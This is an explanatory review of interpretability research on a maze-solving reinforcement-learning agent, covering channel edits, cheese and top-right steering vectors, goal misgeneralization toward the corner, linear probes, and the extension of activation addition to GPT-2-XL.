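Turner suspected that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse. To test this, the researchers picked a target square, found the matching position in the channel's coarser grid, and set the activation there to +5.5. They left the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. They applied the same edit at every step as the mouse moved through the maze.

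The mouse often went to the target and ignored the real cheese. It did so reliably when the target was in the upper right of the maze and less reliably elsewhere. When a commenter asked about the far corners of the largest mazes, one of the researchers guessed offhand that editing about eleven activations would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right.

Editing channel 88 had a similar effect to editing channel 55, but the effect of editing channel 42 seemed limited to certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues also used integrated gradients, the attribution method that Hilton and colleagues used on CoinRun, and found evidence that later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently. They say they don't know how to use channel 42 reliably.

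The value of +5.5 is about nine times what channel 55 normally shows at the cheese. The researchers chose it by hand after trying different values on seed 0. A single activation may need to be that large to replace the group of smaller ones that real cheese produces. But the network never received such a value in training, so the edit shows what the later layers *can* do with the channel, which may differ from what they normally do. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis on an agent for Heist, another Procgen game, gives the same warning about its own edits, most of which worked only at values well outside the normal range.

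### Normalised path probability

To measure retargeting across whole mazes, Mini and colleagues needed a score that didn't automatically punish distant targets. The probability of walking straight to a target, which is the product of the probabilities of all the correct steps, shrinks as the route gets longer. They therefore took the geometric mean of those probabilities:

*P*<sub>path</sub> = (π(*a*₀ | *s*₀) × π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × … × π(*a*ₜ₋₁ | *s*ₜ₋₁))<sup>1/*t*</sup>

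Here *s*₀ is the starting square, *t* is the number of steps on the direct route to the target, and π(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ) is the probability that the policy takes the correct action *a*ᵢ on square *s*ᵢ. If the target is the starting square, the score is the probability of staying put.

Suppose a target is four steps away, and the probabilities of the correct steps are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. Their product is 0.324, so the mouse walks straight to the target about a third of the time. The normalised path probability is the fourth root of 0.324, or about 0.75.

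The normalised path probability is not a success rate, and it can be high even when the mouse rarely walks straight to the target. For example, on a 20-step route, the mouse might take 19 of the steps with probability 0.95 but turn the right way at one fork only 1% of the time. The product of these probabilities is about 0.004, so the mouse will almost never walk straight to the target. The normalised path probability is still 0.76, because the 19 likely steps outweigh the fork. The product, however, underestimates how often the mouse arrives, because a mouse that pauses or briefly turns back can still reach the target.

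For these measurements, the researchers removed the cheese from the first 100 mazes, then targeted every free square in turn. On 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels raised it to 0.695. If the probability were the same at every step of a 20-step route, this increase would make a direct walk about four times as likely.

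Larger edits to a single channel didn't close the gap. This supports the claim that the information about the cheese is spread over several channels and that each contributes. The researchers also tested a subset of seven channels they call "effective", setting each to +2.3. This subset leaves out channels 7, 42, 44 and 99.

### Targets away from the usual route

Retargeting works worse the farther the target is from the path between the mouse's starting square and the top-right corner. With the seven effective channels, the average score falls from roughly 0.9 for squares on that path to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away.

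The unmodified agent is also less likely to go to those squares, which explains part of this decline. Mini and colleagues therefore divided the score after the edit by the score before it. The ratio was above 1 at every distance, so the edit helped even where it rarely got the mouse to the target.

Average scores also fall as mazes get larger, probably in part because larger mazes contain more squares far from the usual route. In the original forum post, the researchers had suggested the opposite trend after looking at one large maze, seed 72,660, where retargeting worked well.

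The agent is also less likely to pursue real cheese that is far from the top-right corner. Editing channel 55 therefore seems to work more like placing cheese somewhere, which the agent may or may not pursue, than like ordering the agent to go there.

### What the eleven channels leave out

Placing real cheese on the target square works better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they didn't identify.

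The network's structure narrows down where those circuits could be. The later layers receive all their input through the steering layer, so any information they use about the cheese must pass through it. If the eleven channels don't carry all of that information, some of the other 117 must carry the rest.

The control with random channels showed no sign of cheese-tracking, but a few of the remaining channels could still carry information about the cheese. Each draw of eleven channels from 117 has only about a 9% chance of including any particular one, so most draws would miss most of these channels and the average would hardly change.

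Real cheese may also work better because it produces a natural pattern of activations in all eleven channels, whereas the edit puts one artificial number in each. If the later layers respond more weakly to these artificial values, some of the gap comes from the crude edit instead of missing channels. Copying the eleven channels from a maze with real cheese on the target square, and scoring the result in the same way, would help separate the two explanations. If the mouse still went to the target less often than it goes to real cheese there, the other channels would have to account for the difference.

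### Goal or belief?

Mini and colleagues say the network contains "redundant, distributed, and retargetable goal representations". "Goal" here could mean the cheese itself or what the agent is trying to do. The eleven channels clearly represent where the cheese is, but whether they also represent the agent's aim is a separate question.

The researchers had described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation", but a commenter on the forum post asked why it wasn't just the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The commenter argued that moving the cheese should change this belief rather than the agent's motivation, and that channel 55 changes in the same way.

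This distinction affects how to interpret the retargeting experiment. Telling someone that their train leaves from platform 6 instead of platform 2 changes where they walk, but not their goal of catching the train.

Peli replied that different channels seem to start different computations, each encouraging the mouse to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. On this account, channels 42 and 88 start different forms of cheese-seeking rather than just duplicating the same information. The different effects of editing channels 42 and 55 fit this account, but they would also fit a network that stores the cheese's location in several formats for different later uses. The researchers didn't know how the later layers used any of the channels.

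Another member of the team defended the word "motivation" by defining the cheese-seeking motivation as the part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a target, where the target follows the cheese whenever there is cheese. Under this definition, changing channel 55 changes the motivation because it changes that computation. The researcher added that any motivation must eventually break down into simple operations that don't look like motivation on their own, so channel 55 can be part of the motivation even if it seems only to encode where the cheese is.

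The commenter accepted that motivation must reduce to simple parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over more capable agents. An agent that makes complicated plans might respond unpredictably to a false belief. Other parts of such an agent might allow more reliable control, and the commenter would reserve the word "values" for those. The researcher agreed that editing beliefs has limits, and said the work was mainly meant to understand how learned motivations are structured, rather than to provide this kind of control.

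By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed mostly about terminology. The commenter's objection still limits what the experiment shows about control, because retargeting the mouse through channel 55 relies on the rest of the network to steer it toward whatever location the channel marks, and the edit doesn't change that tendency.

### Why this network makes the question hard

Philosophers usually distinguish a belief from a desire by the attitude, since both can concern the same thing. Someone can believe that it is hot outside or want it to be. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should try to interpret a system's mechanisms in terms of such attitudes. A bright spot in channel 55 identifies a place, but doesn't by itself show which attitude, if any, the network has towards that place.

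*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a common way to classify an internal state as a belief, desire or intention, though for language models. Researchers list what each typically does, then classify the state if it fits exactly one list. As its title suggests, the paper expresses doubt that examining mechanisms is enough without also examining behaviour.

Channel 55 is hard to classify by this method. It changes when the cheese moves, as a belief should, but it also draws the mouse towards whatever place it marks, as a desire should. The two roles coincide because training never gave the agent a reason to do anything with cheese except reach it. *High-level interpretability*, a 2023 forum post about detecting the objectives of AI systems, has the same problem with maze networks. It predicts that the agent's objective will include the location of its target,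 but says that the post's criteria can't yet distinguish an objective from other information that the agent uses to choose actions.

Details of this network somewhat favour the belief reading. The mouse treats an edited spot much like cheese in the same place, and often ignores edited spots far from the corner. If channel 55 held the final decision about where to go, a value nine times the normal one should be harder to ignore. The limited receptive fields at the steering layer also support this reading, since the network can relate the mouse to distant cheese only in later layers. The length of the walk affects whether the mouse goes, so at least that part of the decision must happen in those later layers.

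### Experiments that would separate the two

Researchers could run a useful experiment with only the existing checkpoint. They could collect mazes with the cheese at the same position in the image, some where the mouse goes for it and some where it doesn't, and compare the channels' activations over the cheese at the decision square. The activations should be about equally strong in both groups if the channels only record location, but stronger when the mouse goes for the cheese if they reflect the agent's pursuit of it. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* makes a related comparison between another channel's signal about the cheese's direction and the mouse's choice at the decision square.

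A more decisive experiment would train the agent to avoid cheese. Researchers could freeze every layer up to the steering layer, so that the eleven channels still marked the cheese, and retrain the later layers with a penalty for touching it. They would then repeat the +5.5 edit to channel 55.

If the mouse now avoided the edited spot, the network would be using the same signal for the opposite goal, and the signal would be better described as information about the cheese's location. If the mouse avoided real cheese but still went to the edited spot, channel 55 would be attracting the mouse by itself, which is closer to what the researchers meant by motivation. The edit might also do nothing because the retrained layers had come to rely on other channels, and the experiment would then have to be repeated with all eleven.

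## What do the cheese vector and the top-right vector do?

The edits to channel 55 change one hand-picked activation. A steering vector changes a whole layer at once, and researchers don't need to know in advance which channels matter. They run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect and take the difference in activations. Then they add or subtract that difference while the network runs on other inputs.

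Mini and colleagues made two steering vectors for the region-5 network. When they subtracted the cheese vector, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. When they added the top-right vector, the mouse often went all the way to the top-right corner. They were surprised that adding the cheese vector or subtracting the top-right vector did almost nothing.

### Computing the cheese vector

Let *A*(*m*, *c*, *p*) be the 32,768 activations at the steering layer for a maze with walls *m*, cheese at *c* and the mouse at *p*. The cheese vector for that maze is

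*v* = *A*(*m*, *c*, start) − *A*(*m*, no cheese, start),

where "start" is the mouse's starting square. At every step of the run, the researchers then replace the layer's activations with

*A*′ = *A*(*m*, *c*, *p*) + α*v*

and let the network finish. Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector, and setting it to +1 adds it. They tried other values but found no appreciable gain.

The table shows the calculation for an invented channel with 2 × 2 positions. The cheese is at the top left. The mouse starts at the bottom left and is at the bottom right by the later step.

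| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start, with cheese | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Start, without cheese | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| **Cheese vector (first row minus second)** | **0.8** | **0.1** | **0** | **0** |
| Later step, with cheese | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Later step, vector subtracted | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Later step, cheese really absent | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

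On the starting square, subtracting the vector gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, by definition. At the later step, the result is close but not exact. The top-left activation is −0.1 instead of −0.2 because the cheese's effect on it depends slightly on where the mouse is. The definition therefore doesn't guarantee that the edit will work once the mouse has moved.

The mouse's position can alter the cheese's effect on an activation only if the activation's receptive field, which is about 17 squares wide at this layer, contains both of them. Subtracting the cheese vector removes every trace of the cheese from the layer if the cheese is at least 19 squares away, horizontally or vertically, from both the starting square and the mouse, which is possible only in the largest mazes. Otherwise, the match is approximate, and it may get worse as the mouse approaches the cheese.

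Mini and colleagues describe the edit, which leaves the weights unchanged, as a custom bias term. An ordinary convolution has one bias per channel, which it adds at all 256 positions whatever the image shows. The cheese vector is also constant throughout a run, but it has a separate value for each position in each channel, so it can change the activations around the cheese without changing distant ones.

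In a follow-up post, Turner says the team chose the layer by subtracting the cheese vector at every available layer and keeping the one that gave interesting results. One reader had expected the method to work almost anywhere early in the network, but Turner recalled that only this layer had worked well, though he hadn't checked recently. This is odd because at the input, the cheese vector is just the picture of the cheese, and subtracting it erases the cheese exactly. Early layers also have smaller receptive fields, so subtraction there should come closer to removing the cheese than it does at the steering layer. Comparing the layers again would be easy and would show whether Turner's recollection is right.

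### The test on 100 mazes

The researchers tested the cheese vector on seeds 0 to 99, computing a new vector for each maze. They recorded the probability that the policy would take the first step towards the cheese from the decision square. Subtracting the vector lowered the median probability from 0.81 to 0.03, and nearly all of the lost probability went to the step towards the top-right corner. The probability of heading for the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, seed 16, where it increased by 0.005. Adding the vector had almost no effect.

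The test uses the policy's probabilities directly, so the random draw of actions can't affect the result. But it covers only one square per maze and doesn't measure how often the mouse eventually reaches the cheese.

An edit this large might have lowered cheese-seeking just by disrupting the network. To check, the researchers added random numbers of about the same size as the vector's entries. This made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, whereas the mouse could still navigate after the cheese vector was subtracted. The two edits are not quite comparable, because the random numbers altered the whole layer, while the cheese vector is zero over much of the grid. Cheese can affect at most about half the positions in each channel.

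A fairer control is to subtract a real cheese vector from a maze with the cheese somewhere else. Subtracting seed 0's vector on seed 3 had no visible effect. Together, the two controls make it unlikely that subtraction works by damaging the network in general.

The original work on the two vectors reports counts only for these decision-square tests and the matching tests for the top-right vector. The evidence on hiding the cheese, moving vectors between mazes and combining vectors comes from individual mazes that the researchers chose to show.

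### Does subtraction hide the cheese?

The researchers first thought that the cheese vector might contain a general motivation to seek cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly, but it didn't. Peli then suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one place in the image.

If he was right, the mouse should behave the same with the vector subtracted and the cheese present as it does with the network unmodified and the cheese removed. Mini and colleagues compared vector fields for both conditions. The fields were practically identical across the whole maze in seeds 0 and 12, but differed in seed 7. The researchers report that they also differed in a few other mazes. They conclude that hiding the cheese is an important part of what subtraction does, but not all of it.

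Seed 7 is a U-shaped maze, as Procgen's smallest mazes always are. In a maze that small, the mouse is never more than a few squares from the cheese, so many activations depend on both. The match should be poorest in such a maze, though one example can't establish a pattern. Measuring the difference between the two conditions in all 100 mazes and comparing it with maze size would test this.

Even where subtracting the vector hides the cheese, it has little practical use in this game. Computing the vector requires an image of the same maze without cheese, and anyone who can produce that image could give it to the network directly. The result matters more because it shows that the network's later layers still work when someone edits their input with simple arithmetic, even though this never happened during training.

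The cheese vector includes differences in all 128 channels, which may be why subtracting it has a much larger effect than setting only channel 55 to zero.

### Making the top-right vector

A member of the team told Turner that if this kind of editing worked in general, there should be more than one useful vector. Turner had already looked for others in January 2023 and failed. He gave his next idea a 30% chance of working on the first try, and it worked.

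The idea came from an observation of Peli's. The mouse is more drawn to the top right when the highest square it can reach there is closer to the extreme corner. Turner therefore edited the maze to open a corridor to that corner. An isolated empty square in the corner was not enough, because the mouse had to be able to reach it. With *m*′ as the altered maze, the top-right vector is

*u* = *A*(*m*′, *c*, start) − *A*(*m*, *c*, start).

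The formula printed in Mini and colleagues' paper subtracts the altered maze from the original and leaves the cheese out of the altered maze. The paper's illustration of the method does the subtraction the other way round, and Turner's post keeps the cheese in both mazes. Adding the vector computed from the printed formula would subtract the corridor instead of adding it.

On seed 0, where the mouse normally stops short of the corner, adding the top-right vector sends it all the way up the rightmost column. Turner shows similar changes on seeds 2 and 22, but none on seed 1, a 3 × 3 maze. He reports that small mazes are usually less affected.

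On seed 0, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding the whole vector had a strong one. Multiplying it by 5 or 10 had little further effect. At 20 times the vector, the policy broke down, and the mouse became much more likely to go down or left wherever it was.

In the 100-maze test, adding the vector raised the probability of stepping towards the top-right corner at the decision square, but subtracting it did not lower that probability.

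### Why each vector works in only one direction

Turner wrote of the failed subtraction, "I wish I knew why." The best explanation so far is that the cheese vector represents visible cheese at a certain place in the maze, and the top-right vector represents a visible path to the corner.

Peli proposed that subtracting the cheese vector removes a signal that is present, while adding it strengthens a signal that the network has already detected. A commenter on Turner's post proposed a similar explanation for why the top-right vector works the other way round. The original maze has no corridor, so adding the vector would supply the missing signal, while subtracting it would have no signal to remove.

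The vectors' definitions alone support part of this account. Adding *v* on the starting square of a maze without cheese gives exactly the activations of the maze with cheese, so the mouse must behave there as it would with real cheese. Likewise, subtracting *u* on the starting square of the altered maze gives exactly the activations of the original one. Both vectors can therefore have an effect whether added or subtracted, and the failures apply only to mazes where the signal was already present or already absent.

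What still needs explaining is why a doubled signal has no more effect than a normal one. A network built from ReLUs can easily behave this way. Suppose a later layer computes

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1),

where *x* is the strength of the cheese signal. This function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* does, then stays flat. If real cheese gives *x* = 1, subtracting 1 lowers *f* from 1 to 0, but adding 1 leaves it at 1.

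Nobody has shown that the maze network contains such a function. A commenter suggested looking for one by increasing the vector's strength in small steps and measuring how the next few layers respond. If the response flattens just above the normal strength, those layers impose the limit; otherwise, the limit comes from later in the network.

The agent often misses the cheese, so in many mazes the probability of heading for it has plenty of room to rise. A simpler account of the cheese vector, that this probability was already high, can therefore be only a partial explanation.

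In the region-6 network, adding its cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking on seed 0, although the network otherwise responded to the method much as the region-5 network did. If a ceiling explains the region-5 result, the ceiling must differ between networks with the same architecture.

Mini and colleagues instead suggest that the network tracks how high a priority the corner is, and that adding the top-right vector raises this priority. Another commenter pointed out that subtracting a priority should have some effect even in a maze with no corridor. The failure of subtraction therefore favours a signal about the path over a priority. The commenter suggested repeating the experiment at a later layer, where a priority would be more likely to appear.

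### Using a vector in another maze

Both vectors sometimes work in mazes other than the ones they were computed from, so neither just records the whole layout of its original maze. The cases where they fail suggest what they contain.

| Vector | Computed on | Used on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Seed 0 | Seed 795 | Mouse ignores the cheese |
| Cheese | Seed 0 | Seed 3 | No visible effect |
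| Top-right | Seed 0 | Seed 2 | Mouse goes to the corner |
| Top-right | Seed 0 | Seed 28 | Mouse tends to go up and then right, but not quite to the corner |
| Top-right | Seed 1 | Seed 60 | Mouse goes to the middle of the maze |

Seeds 0 and 795 have different walls and colours, but the cheese is at the same position in the image. Judging by eye, Mini and colleagues report that a cheese vector works in another maze only if the cheese there is within about two squares of where it was in the original maze.

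A limit of about two squares makes sense because the layer is coarse. Its 16 × 16 grid covers 25 × 25 maze squares, so moving the cheese two squares shifts the activations by about 1.3 grid positions, and the old and new signals can still overlap. If the cheese moves much farther, the subtraction changes activations where there is no cheese and leaves the signal at the cheese's new position unchanged.

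The last row of the table suggests that the top-right vector is also tied to a place in the image. Seed 1 is a 3 × 3 maze in the middle of the 25 × 25 grid, so its top-right corner is almost at the centre of the image. If the added corridor was there too, the vector would mark the centre. In the much larger maze of seed 60, the mouse went to the centre, which Turner calls strange pathing. A signal about a particular place would produce this behaviour, whereas a general motivation to go to the top-right corner should have sent the mouse to the corner of the new maze.

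### Using both vectors at once

Turner also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, and the change in its policy looked roughly like the sum of the changes from each edit alone. The researchers had thought the edits might interfere with each other. In their paper, they claim only that the edits sometimes don't, and they give an example rather than a count.

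The locations of the two signals may explain the result. A pixel in a corner of the image affects only a small part of each channel at this layer. If the cheese is far from the corner, the two vectors mostly change different activations, and the next several convolutional layers process them separately. Cheese close to the corner would be a harder test.

Both edits also make the corner more attractive relative to the cheese, so a decision-square score can't show whether their effects add up, especially when one edit has already lowered the probability of seeking cheese to almost zero. The vector fields are more informative because they show each edit's effect in parts of the maze where the other has little influence.

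### The other maze networks

Turner had avoided looking at results from the other region-*n* networks so that he could make a fair prediction. He gave an 80% probability that subtracting the cheese vector would visibly work in at least seven of the other 14. He judged that it worked in nearly all of them. The region-1 network never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to reduce. The region-2 network rarely does, which made its result ambiguous.

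With the region-14 network, the mouse weakly avoided the cheese after the subtraction. If the subtraction only hid the cheese, the mouse should be indifferent to its location, so subtracting the full vector may remove too much. Turner suggests a smaller coefficient.

These results show that the method works for more than one training run. But all 15 networks have the same architecture and play the same game, and similar steering failed in the Heist agent.

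### From mazes to language models

Turner saw the maze results as a reason to try the same arithmetic on language models. He conjectured that researchers could change properties such as a model's niceness by running the model on two contrasting prompts and adding the difference in activations to later runs. Early in the project, he gave a 60% chance that such edits could quickly change a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% when other maze vectors failed, then raised it to 65% after further results and after learning of related work.

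In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They write that their earlier work on the maze agent "developed activation addition in RL policy networks", and they cite it as a reason to expect the method to work best in middle layers. Turner, Mini and Monte MacDiarmid worked on both projects.

The calculation has the same form as in the maze. Let *h*₊ and *h*₋ be a layer's activations for two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". For a user's prompt with activations *h*, the edited activations are

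*h*′ = *h* + *c*(*h*₊ − *h*₋).

The coefficient *c* sets the strength, typically between 3 and 15. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, GPT-2-XL completed "I hate you because" with a compliment instead of an insult.

Turner and colleagues also computed a vector from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt, then added it while the model continued a sentence about going up to a friend. They generated 200 continuations for each of the model's 48 layers. At the best layer, over 90% of the continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without the vector. On a general knowledge test of 29,774 sentences, the vector barely changed the model's answers.

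The GPT-2-XL results are stronger evidence of useful control than the maze results, because the same vector can influence many different prompts, whereas a cheese vector works only for cheese near one place. The method doesn't always succeed, though. The team searched for an hour without finding a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write in French.

The maze agent was one of several starting points for research on steering models through their activations. Turner and colleagues credit Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) and Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) with pioneering this approach in language models. Those groups used optimization to find their vectors, while activation addition only requires subtracting one set of activations from another. Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method for making models more truthful.

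Researchers are still developing these methods. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) both cite Turner and colleagues' work, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) is about their reliability.

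## What have later probing and localisation studies found?

Adding or subtracting a vector at the steering layer changes where the mouse goes, but it doesn't show which part of the network determines whether the mouse heads for the cheese or the corner. Later studies of the same weights narrow this down. In the last convolutional layer, some channels represent a direction of movement, and when the cheese is outside its training region, that direction often leads to the corner. Linear probes can detect the cheese at nearly every layer. A study of another Procgen agent, which has several targets instead of one, found that it represents them differently.

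### Channels for up and right

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a capstone project for the AI safety training programme ARENA, investigates why the mouse goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. It compares activations between mazes and then switches channels off, without using trained probes or copying activations from other mazes.

One study began by looking for channels whose activations changed a lot between two mazes that differ by one wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse has to go up in one maze and right in the other. A channel with the same activations in both mazes can't encode that difference.

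Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer changed the most. The author summed its 64 activations after the final ReLU, just before flattening, for eight mazes (two originals and their rotated copies). The sum was 36.7 and 35.3 in the two mazes where the path to the cheese led up, and at most 10.4 in the other six. Summing discards the activations' positions, but the only spatial pattern the author saw was high values around the mouse. Channels are numbered separately in each layer, so the channels here are unrelated to those with the same numbers at the steering layer.

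The author then tested 25 × 25 mazes with the mouse on the decision square and a sum above 30 in channel 121, and ran the same test on channel 73 for moves to the right. The table shows the percentage of mazes in which each move was the most likely. "That way" means up for channel 121 and right for channel 73.

| Channel and position of cheese | Cheese that way, mouse goes | Cheese that way, mouse doesn't | Corner that way, mouse goes | Corner that way, mouse doesn't |
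|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 121, inside training region | 99.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 121, outside training region | 34.7 | 4.4 | 60.4 | 0.5 |
| 73, inside training region | 98 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 73, outside training region | 33 | 0 | 65 | 2 |

With the cheese outside the training region, the mouse still went up 95% of the time when channel 121 had a high sum, but up was now the way to the corner in 61% of the mazes. The author concludes that the final layers respond to a high value as if the path to the cheese were up in every maze, and that the channel becomes unreliable when the cheese is somewhere new.

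The same figures also fit a simpler description, in which channel 121 represents moving up, whatever the reason. The two descriptions agreed in training because the right move was always towards the cheese. If the simpler one is correct, the network has made much of its choice before this layer, and the channel shows the result of the misgeneralization rather than its source.

Channel 121 doesn't determine the move alone. Outside the training region, when the channel was high, the mouse didn't go up in 11% of the mazes where the cheese was up (4.4 out of 39.1), but in under 1% of those where the corner was up. Other channels apparently outweigh channel 121 more often when it supports a move toward the cheese.

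The contrast between the two kinds of maze is probably somewhat exaggerated. The author notes that the decision square is closer to both the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in its training region, and that the comparison didn't control for this.

### Switching channel 121 off

To test whether channel 121 affects the mouse, the author generated 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where the mouse seldom needs to go up. The unmodified agent almost never succeeded on 25 × 25 mazes of this kind, but it found the cheese in 40% of the smaller ones. Setting the channel to zero raised this to 52%. In 15.7% of the mazes, only the edited agent succeeded, and in 3.5% only the original did, a difference far too large to be chance.

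The four published percentages add up to 98 instead of 100. The missing two points probably belong to the mazes where both versions failed, because the other three percentages match the 40% and 52% in the text.

This is good evidence that channel 121 pushes the mouse up, but weaker evidence that it pulls the mouse towards the top-right corner specifically, because removing any upward push should help when the cheese is at the bottom. A useful follow-up would put the cheese in the top-left corner. Zeroing the channel should then hurt performance if the channel represents "up", and hurt it much less if the channel mainly serves the pull towards the top right.

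The author lists ten such channels, with directions such as left, down, or "up or right", but checked only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes. Zeroing 16 important channels together changed the policy a great deal, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese in the maze the author used. The author notes that this test is flawed because some channels never come near zero in normal play (channel 7 ranges from about 20 to 55), so zero is an extreme value for them.

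### Where the pull to the corner arises

The capstone's hypothesis is that many components each push for a particular action, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and the final layers add up these pushes. Explaining misgeneralization would then mean explaining why the components activate for the path to the corner. A commenter said this was essentially shard theory's picture of the network, and the author agreed.

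The eleven cheese-tracking channels mark the cheese after eight convolutions, and the direction channels appear after 15. The network must therefore do much of the conversion from locations to a direction in the seven convolutions between them. The corner's influence may begin earlier, since the top-right vector works at the steering layer, and later layers can evidently use information about the corner already present there.

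The post offers what it calls a wild guess about why the pull to the corner exists. The mouse first learned to go to the corner, then gradually learned to seek cheese, and training stopped once it always succeeded, before the old goal had disappeared. Retraining the agent and saving its weights along the way could test this.

The regular layout of Procgen mazes may also explain why the channels are so easy to interpret. In an opening between two cells, the mouse can move only vertically or only horizontally. The author wonders whether the network has separate circuits for the two kinds of square, and whether a clear "go up" channel would exist in less regular mazes.

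### Maps, saliency and clusters

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried several visual methods on the maze weights. They first looked at channels one at a time. In the first layer they saw walls, paths and corners, but no channel obviously responded to the mouse or the cheese. In the second IMPALA block they saw several maps with activity near the mouse, but none that singled out the cheese.

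They then treated each position in a layer as one point, whose coordinates are its activations in all the channels, and grouped similar points with clustering algorithms. In the first layer this gave a much clearer result. Every group corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, a straight path or a corner. The cheese therefore stands out in the *combination* of channels even where no single channel marks it. (The first layer's points have 64 coordinates, which supports the width of 64 channels inferred earlier from the usual design.)

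The clustering mostly failed at the steering layer. One method put a large part of the grid in a single group and many other positions in groups of their own. Mini and colleagues found cheese-tracking channels in this layer by eye, so failing to find the cheese with one method is weak evidence that a layer doesn't represent it.

Trim and Grayston also made saliency maps, which are attribution maps like those for CoinRun. In one maze, the map showed strong attribution near the cheese, but the mouse moved away from it, towards the top-right corner. They suggested that the corner might be a subgoal on the way to the cheese. To test this, they placed the mouse in that corner. Its probability of moving down was about 51%, and its probability of moving left, towards the cheese, was less than 10%, so the idea failed in that maze. These tests used individual mazes and don't measure how common the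 behaviour is.

### Probes for the cheese

A linear probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight and uses the sum to predict some fact about the maze. Researchers train only the probe's weights and don't change the network.

Before Turner's team published its results, TurnTrout asked forecasters whether linear probes at the steering layer would recover the cheese's coordinates with more than 70% accuracy. One forecaster gave a 60% chance, after subtracting ten points for the possibility that the team trained the probe badly, and another gave a 70% chance. No published result has been confirmed for the region-5 network or any other region-*n* network.

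A linear probe for the cheese's position would probably succeed because of channel 55. If the channel's activations are 0.8 higher at the cheese than elsewhere, the probe can multiply each activation by its column number and add the results. The total then rises by 0.8 for every column the cheese moves to the right. A second set of weights does the same for rows. The probe would confirm what the activation maps already show and also measure how precisely the layer encodes the position.

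The closest completed work is *Exploring shard-like behavior*, a course project that trained probes on the same maze network to predict whether a maze contained cheese and how far the cheese was from the mouse in a straight line. The mazes were 15 × 15 squares with no inner walls.

Probes for the presence of cheese were perfectly accurate at most layers and about 90% accurate at the policy head. Probes limited to the activations most correlated with the answer needed more than 100 activations to do well after the first residual block, more than 50 after the second, and only one at the steering layer.

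The author interprets this as a sign of increasingly abstract features, but receptive field size explains at least part of it. By the earlier calculation, an activation can depend on a patch about five squares wide after the first residual block and about eight squares wide after the second. No single activation at either point could therefore detect cheese everywhere in a maze 15 squares wide. At the steering layer, one activation near the centre can depend on the whole maze.

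The results for distance show a similar jump. Probes on the early layers did badly however many activations they used. At the steering layer, a probe with 10,000 activations explained 98% of the variation in distance (*R*² = 0.98). The first residual block of the third IMPALA block did best overall, and even one activation there helped noticeably.

Some arithmetic shows why the early layers fail. Suppose each activation depends on the mouse or on the cheese, but never on both. A linear probe can then only produce estimates of the form *f*(mouse) + *g*(cheese). Put the mouse at 0 or 10 on a line and the cheese at 1 or 9. The true distances require

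*f*(0) + *g*(1) = 1 and *f*(10) + *g*(9) = 1, but *f*(0) + *g*(9) = 9 and *f*(10) + *g*(1) = 9.

The first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 18, although both sums contain the same four terms. An accurate distance probe therefore needs activations that each depend on both objects. In a maze this size, the steering layer is the first probed layer where one activation can cover both objects wherever they are. The probe's score at that layer should fall in 25 × 25 mazes, which are too large for one activation to always cover both.

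The score of 0.98 may also be inflated by overfitting, because the regression has 10,000 inputs and a 15 × 15 space allows only 50,400 arrangements of mouse and cheese. The results with few activations are more convincing.

The author also measured, without a probe, how much adding cheese changes each layer. The cheese stayed in the bottom-left corner while the mouse's position moved away from it along the diagonal. The early layers changed by about the same amount at every distance. Later layers, especially the linear layer with 256 outputs, changed more when the mouse was near the cheese, and this effect had mostly faded by about four squares away. This matches the vector fields, in which the cheese affected the mouse's moves only when it was nearby.

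In ordinary mazes the agent often goes much farther than four squares for cheese, so four squares is not a general limit. Cheese in the bottom-left corner is about as far from the training region as possible. The author acknowledges that mazes without walls are also unlike anything in training and that there was no causal test, and suggests looking for a distance signal in the third block and editing it.

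### What a probe can and cannot prove

A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of a layer's activations can recover a fact, but it doesn't show that the network's later layers use that fact. Cheese appears in the image as a yellow patch, so it would be surprising if its presence left no readable trace in the following layers.

A comment on *High-level interpretability* makes a related argument against using probes to measure how much information a layer has about a concept. Each layer is computed from the one before, so by the data processing inequality, no layer can contain more information about the cheese than the image does. If a distance probe does better on later layers, it is because the network has made the distance easier to read.

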